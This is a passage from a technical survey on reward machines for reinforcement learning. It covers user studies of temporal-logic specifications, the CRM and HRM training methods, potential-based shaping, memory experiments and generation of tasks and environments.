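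Simpler questions give better results. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked students and researchers with some training in LTL to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. After a first round with 90 students to develop the questions, they found these error rates:

| Participants | Errors in reading formulas | Errors in writing formulas |
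|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, interviewed as they worked | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always". In the coffee task, this would turn the rule □¬decoration into ¬decoration, which applies only to the first step, so a machine compiled from it would ignore any decoration the agent broke later. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and most of the 11 thought that "x until y" could be true even if y never happened. The same confusion arises with the instruction not to enter the mail room until the coffee has arrived.

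People did much better still in *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025). Fifteen people, most without AI training, saw a list of goals or a table of rewards for a simple robot task and picked the matching video from three. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. But the tasks were deterministic, had six or seven facts to keep track of and didn't allow loops, so a fault like the pick-and-drop loop couldn't arise. Choosing among three videos is also much easier than ruling out every bad run.

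Another 15 people wrote specifications for behaviour they saw in a video, and did much worse: 18% of their goals and 47% of their reward tables were correct. Many listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" as a goal, although the robot had put the suitcase down by the end. When new videos showed which facts had become false, five more participants got 73% of goals and 67% of reward tables right. The suitcase mistake suggests that people think of a task as a series of stages, which a reward machine can represent directly. Rani and colleagues suggest comparing reward machines with goals and rewards in future work. None of these studies showed people an automaton, so they don't show whether a reward machine drawn as a graph is easier to check than a formula.

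### Diagrams, examples and counterexamples

Supporters of formal specifications can reply that nobody should have to check a formula on its own, since diagrams, example runs and counterexamples might make its consequences easier to see. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* discusses a tool that draws a formula as a timeline, along with short explanations that link each part of the formula to the original request. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) instead presents an interface that limits laypeople to a start condition, an end condition and a constraint on what happens in between, because its designers judged that general LTLf would take too long to learn.

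The evidence that examples help is weak so far. Hurley and colleagues repeated the capture-the-flag test in a simpler form, with 55 participants and only two possible answers. Some participants had to construct example runs before answering. They needed three winning runs that obeyed the specification to approve it, or one losing run to reject it. One of these groups also had a program that rejected any run that broke the specification.

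| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, although the examples nearly doubled the time. Without feedback, 34% of the runs that people constructed broke the specification. When a specification was flawed, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have supplied runs that obeyed it, and three winning runs cannot show whether a losing run exists.

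One participant's better strategy was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught. A model checker searches exhaustively for ways this could happen, and Hurley and colleagues suggest that programs could show people such edge cases automatically. For the faulty coffee machine, a person would see "decoration, coffee, office: reward 1" without having to think of that case.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for LTLf. Like L\*LM, the program looks for a trace on which two candidate formulas disagree, but it asks a person about the trace instead of a language model. It keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the answers so far. If no trace separates two formulas, they are equivalent, and the program doesn't need to ask the person to choose between them.

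In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. The program's guess requires only a delivery at some point after each pick-up. The program asks the user about the run "pick-up, pick-up, delivery", and when the user rejects it, the program adopts the stricter formula. The process takes 16 questions if the user also gives a hint in plain English, and 20 otherwise.

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 formulas. It always found the right formula when it compared its guess with every other candidate, with up to 5.1 million candidates in all. After ten initial traces, it needed 6.2 more questions on average, or 2.5 if it asked only about runs that the environment allowed. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

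These tests used a simulated person who always labelled traces correctly. A real user would sometimes make mistakes, and one wrong answer is enough to eliminate the right formula. If someone judges each trace correctly 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row is 44%. People may well be more accurate, since they compare a trace with what they want and don't have to interpret a formula, but nobody has measured their accuracy on this task. The program also can't ask about anything for which the designer hasn't chosen a proposition.

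## Training an agent with a reward machine

Once a reward machine has passed its checks, the simplest way to train an agent with it is to run a standard learning algorithm on the product MDP. The agent sees the machine's state, but the algorithm makes no other use of the machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared this baseline with methods that also use the machine's transitions and rewards to speed up learning.

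### Learning on the product MDP

In the baseline, Q-learning keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in environment state s and machine state u. After a step that earns r and leads to s′ and u′, it computes a target

y = r + γ · max over a′ of q(s′, u′, a′)

or y = r if the episode has ended. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the target, by α · (y − q), where α is the learning rate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.

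Each step updates only the estimate for the current machine state. An agent that reaches the office a hundred times without coffee therefore learns nothing about how to get there with coffee, although the route is the same.

### Reusing each step for every machine state

Given the label of a step, the machine determines what that step would have earned in any machine state. Counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) uses this to turn each real step into one experience per machine state. Suppose the agent enters the office from the corridor before it has any coffee, so the label is {office}. CRM produces two experiences:

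| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | Target with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (actual) | u₀ | 0 | 0.9 × the best estimate at ⟨office, u₀⟩ |
| u₁ (counterfactual) | done | 1 | 1 |

If all estimates start at 0 and α is 0.5, the estimate for entering the office in u₁ rises to 0.5, although the agent has never fetched coffee. When it later fetches some and returns to the corridor, its estimates already favor entering the office.

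With tabular Q-learning, CRM converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The standard proof also requires each experience to occur with its true probability. Counterfactual experiences meet this requirement because the environment moves from s to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) whatever state the machine is in. The argument would fail if s left out something relevant. For example, if a robot moves more slowly when it carries coffee and s doesn't record the load, its steps without coffee would give wrong predictions for u₁.

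The released code, in *rm_environment.py*, skips machine states that the previous step has ruled out. After the label {coffee}, for example, the machine must be in u₁, so the code generates no experience for u₀ at the next step.

Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), the method from the 2018 paper, uses the same idea but keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state. When Q-values are stored in tables, the two methods make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM trains one small network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as input. CRM is much easier to add to existing algorithms because it only adds extra experiences to the stored steps the network learns from. But in one test it needed a larger network to match QRM, with three layers of 1,024 units compared with six layers of 64 for each of QRM's networks.

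### Learning one skill per transition

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) splits the task into *options*, which are policies that run until a termination condition is met. Each option is trained to move the machine from one specific state to another. Its reward is the machine's own reward plus a bonus for reaching the intended state and, optionally, a penalty for reaching a different one. A higher-level policy chooses the next option. In a task that requires both coffee and mail, it can learn to fetch whichever is closer first. As in CRM, every step the agent takes in the environment updates all the options.

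HRM often learns quickly because the options earn a bonus at every stage, but it can settle on a suboptimal policy. Suppose one coffee station is three steps from the start and 12 from the office, while another is five steps from the start and four from the office. The option for fetching coffee learns to go to the first station, because the bonus arrives sooner there. The delivery then takes 15 steps instead of nine, and with γ = 0.9 its return is 0.23 instead of 0.43. The higher-level policy can't correct this, because only one option leads from u₀ to u₁. A designer could fix this case by splitting u₁ into two states, one for each station, so that the higher-level policy could choose between two options.

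### Adding intermediate rewards

Potential-based shaping assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state and changes the reward to

r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on are the potentials along a run, the discounted extra rewards add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

because everything else cancels, provided that terminal states have a potential of 0. All runs from the same state therefore gain or lose the same amount. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) derive the same result for Q-values: shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in s, so the best action stays the best.

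Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential from the machine alone. The calculation is like the one for machine states in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, except that it doesn't discount the immediate reward:

v(u) = max over labels σ of [δᵣ(u, σ) + γ · v(δᵤ(u, σ))]

This requires a simple machine, because the calculation is done without access to the environment state. For the coffee machine with γ = 0.9, v(u₁) is 1, because one more label completes the delivery, and v(u₀) is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Both terminal states have a value of 0.

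The published formula is Φ = −v, although Φ = v is the natural choice. The table shows the reward for each transition under both formulas.

| Transition | Unshaped | Φ = v | Φ = −v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait in u₀ | 0 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Fetch coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break a decoration in u₀ | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wait in u₁ | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Break a decoration in u₁ | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Deliver | 1 | 0 | 2 |

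With Φ = v, the agent receives a penalty for waiting but not for making progress. With Φ = −v, it receives a small reward for waiting and a large one for breaking a decoration.

Camacho and colleagues used the same formula in 2019, and their diagram of the coffee machine has the same numbers as the last column, so the minus sign is not a misprint. Both papers say the sign encourages the agent to move towards completing the task, which is hard to reconcile with a reward for waiting. *rm_environment.py* doesn't resolve this, because another file calculates the potential.

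Either sign of Φ preserves the optimal policies. With Φ = −v, waiting in u₁ forever earns a total of 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1, the same as breaking a decoration immediately. A delivery on the nth step earns 1 + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which is always more than 1 and is higher for earlier deliveries.

The sign of the potential Φ does affect how the agent explores. Shaping is equivalent to adding the potential to Q-learning's initial estimates, a 2003 result also cited in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026). In their gridworld experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues started every estimate at 2 so that untried actions would look attractive. For the coffee machine, Φ = −v lowers these estimates to 1.1 in u₀ and 1.0 in u₁, just above or equal to the highest returns possible there, so the agent needs less practice to learn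 which actions are bad. Φ = v would raise the estimates to 2.9 and 3.0. If the estimates started at 0 instead, Φ = v would be the better choice, because Φ = −v would make untried actions look worse than they could be. A designer who copies the formula should therefore also check the initial estimates.

Shaping also removes the small gain left from repeatedly picking up and dropping an object. With γ = 0.99, let the potential be 0.2/0.99, or about 0.202, while the agent holds the object and 0 otherwise. Picking it up then adds 0.2 to the reward, each step spent holding it subtracts a small amount, and dropping it subtracts 0.202. These penalties come at least one step after the pickup, so discounting makes the total exactly zero.

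### Results in four environments

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the methods in two gridworlds and two continuous environments. The continuous environments were the water world, where the agent moves around a box and has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order, and the half-cheetah, a simulated robot with six joints.

| Environment | Tasks | Runs per method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
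| Office gridworld | 4, learned together | 60 | CRM optimal; HRM faster at first, then overtaken |
| Minecraft-like gridworld | 10, learned together | 60, on 10 maps | Same pattern, with a wider gap to the baseline |
| Water world | 10, learned together | 20, on 10 maps | CRM best; HRM faster at first |
| Half-cheetah: laps between two points | 1 | 20 | CRM about 9 laps, HRM about 6 |
| Half-cheetah: reach a distant point | 1 | 20 | HRM under 90 steps; CRM 120 in some runs, but unreliable |

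CRM and HRM beat the baseline in every experiment. Their lead was largest when the agent learned several tasks together, because one step can then produce experiences for every state of every task's machine. When the agent learned only the hardest office task, CRM still did best, but by a smaller margin.

The half-cheetah tasks show when each method works. In the lap task, HRM ran to a point at full speed and overshot it because its option took no account of the turn. CRM learned to slow down beforehand. The second task is a chain of five checkpoints with a reward of 1,000 at the last. Counterfactual experiences helped little because no machine state earns that reward until the robot has physically reached the end. HRM did better because its options earn a bonus at each checkpoint, and in this task it is right to run through checkpoints at full speed.

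Shaping helped CRM and the baseline in the gridworlds but made HRM worse, and the researchers could not identify why. In the water world, with all ten tasks, it made every method worse. Camacho and colleagues had found something similar with QRM in 30 runs per environment, where shaping clearly helped in both gridworlds but not in the water world. The minus sign in Φ = −v may be part of the reason. This potential moves the correct values in u₁ of the coffee machine to between 1 and 2, while a new neural network's estimates usually start near 0. *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2021) instead builds the rewards so that Q-values are centred around zero, which suits neural networks. With the machine's states and shaped rewards, a deep Q-learning agent could learn robot tasks from images, whereas the ordinary version had failed to learn even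 very simple ones.

The extra updates take computing time. A run on all ten Minecraft-like tasks took 1.3 minutes with the baseline, 49 with CRM and 62 with HRM. In the water world, the times were 3.1, 23 and 37 hours. CRM's networks also trained on more samples after each step, so CRM looks better when the methods are compared by number of steps than by computing time. Even with more time, the baseline would not always have caught up. On the lap task, it was no better than random after 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

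### What agents learn without the machine state

The baseline agent in these experiments already receives the machine state, so the advantage of CRM and HRM over it must come from how they use the machine's structure, not from memory. Measuring what the machine state itself contributes requires withholding it and testing whether the agent can infer it from the history.

Allchin (2026) ran such a test with hidden automata in *When Does Reward Teach State?*. In each episode, a sequence of symbols moves an automaton from state to state. The agent chooses about half the symbols, and the environment picks the rest at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state. Allchin compared the agent's success with the best possible and trained a simple classifier to read the automaton's state from the agent's neural network.

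The network could represent the state. When Allchin trained it directly to predict the state, its predictions were always correct, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. Learning from rewards was much less reliable. In one task, the sequence had to contain an even number of 1s. An agent trained with A2C, a fairly weak algorithm, scored 0.66 of the best possible, about the same as random play (0.67), and five times as much training made no difference. PPO, a stronger algorithm, reached about 0.8.

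Allchin then tested PPO on 153 random automata with three to seven states. In 103 of them, no symbol led from two different states to the same state. Agents failed to learn the state of 86 of these *permutation automata*, compared with 20 of the other 50, possibly because random symbols hide the effect of early choices. In the even-number task, a single random symbol at the end makes both outcomes equally likely, whatever the agent did before.

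The coffee machine is not a permutation automaton, because "coffee" leads to u₁ from both u₀ and u₁. A machine that rewards every second delivery is one, because each delivery swaps its two states. An agent without access to that machine may well fail to track its state. Shaping also helped when Allchin used potentials computed from the true automaton. The classifier then beat guessing by 30 percentage points on the even-number task, about as much as when the network was also trained to predict the true state. But computing these potentials requires knowing the automaton, and a designer who knows it could simply give the agent the automaton's state.

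High reward without knowledge of the state was rare. Only two of the 106 failures scored at least 0.85 of the best possible.

### When the machine state is not enough memory

A reward machine's state records what matters for the reward, which may be less than the agent needs to act. Malegaonkar and colleagues used a grid with an invisible path to a visible goal. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, so it has to remember where the path goes. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal. A machine with one non-terminal state can express this reward, but that state contains no information about the path.

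The researchers combined six network designs with two exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for seeing something new, and trained each combination ten times. Without a bonus, the five designs with memory reached the goal in 14% to 20% of episodes. One of the bonuses raised this to 63% for GatedDeltaNet and 56% for RetNet, two newer designs, but only to 17% for LSTM and 18% for GRU, two older recurrent networks. The design without memory fell from 6% to zero. In a second environment, the agent had to find and remember a single object, and the bonus raised the success rates of LSTM, GRU and RetNet from chance level to above 90%. In a third, the agent saw a fixed sequence and had to repeat it backwards. Exploring could reveal nothing new there, and the bonuses made almost no difference.

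Changing the rewards on the invisible path had large effects:

- A penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path reduced every design to zero without a bonus. The agents stayed on cells they knew to be safe until time ran out.
- A reward of 0.1 for each step forward along the path raised RetNet to 75% and GatedDeltaNet to 67% without a bonus.
- A tiny reward for going back to familiar cells, designed to arrive as often as the reward for progress, left the designs with memory at 2% to 7%.

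The penalty and the reward for familiar cells both leave the optimal policy unchanged, but they stopped agents from finding it. Shaping that rewards an agent for waiting could also stop the agent from finding the optimal policy, even though the shaping is guaranteed not to change that policy.

### Generating tasks and environments together

In 2022, Toro Icarte and colleagues did not know how to train a policy that would work with reward machines that were not used in training. One approach is to train on many random reward machines, but a random task is often impossible in a random environment. For example, the task may require a red door when the environment has none.

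In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) generated reward machines with one to five transitions and, separately, MiniGrid environments with one to six rooms. Only 2.7% of the resulting pairs were solvable, and an agent trained on random pairs solved almost none of the test problems.

ATLAS generates tasks and grids together. It stores task-grid pairs where the agent's best return so far is well above its current estimates, which suggests that the pair is solvable but not yet mastered. Impossible pairs drop out because they never yield any reward. One version also edits stored pairs, for example by adding a machine state or moving an object. If the agent gets only halfway through a task, ATLAS can make the halfway state the new goal or start a new problem from there. The policy receives the machine as a graph, encoded by a neural network that accepts machines of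 different shapes.

Across five training runs, the share of solvable pairs in the store grew to nearly 100%. On 150 hand-designed problems, the agents did far better than agents trained on random pairs. In one of these problems, the agent must reach a square, but unlocking the door to one of the squares makes the rest of the task impossible. The version with edits learned faster, and it did about as well when it started with only one-room grids containing one object and one-transition tasks.

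The advantage disappeared when the researchers restricted each task to objects in its grid. This made 83.4% of pairs solvable, and random training and ATLAS then both solved about 92% of the test problems. ATLAS was also less successful when the training tasks were more complex. When the machines could branch, the success rate on the test problems dropped by about 35%.

### Beyond gridworlds and simulated robots

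Most training experiments with reward machines use gridworlds, simple games or simulated robots. Some experiments with generated machines use somewhat richer simulations. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained agents in a three-dimensional Minecraft-like world, and Parac and Ardon trained agents from images.

Allchin took some automata from real sources. Seven came from records of business and medical processes, such as procurement and loan applications. Agents learned all seven, none of which was a permutation automaton. A 20-state automaton that checks the digits of product barcodes was much harder, and the agent's network showed almost no sign of tracking its state. These automata are approximations extracted from logs and code, and the agents trained on the automata, not in the workplaces they came from.

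There seems to be little published work on training language-model agents with reward machines. Allchin's preliminary experiments with Qwen2.5 models come close, but the models had to track a hidden automaton without being given its state, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. When asked for the state of a counter after eight symbols, fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters achieved 48% to 62% of the possible improvement over guessing, but only 13% to 25% after 24 symbols. With reinforcement learning, five of six runs on a seven-state counter nearly reached the best possible return, then declined.
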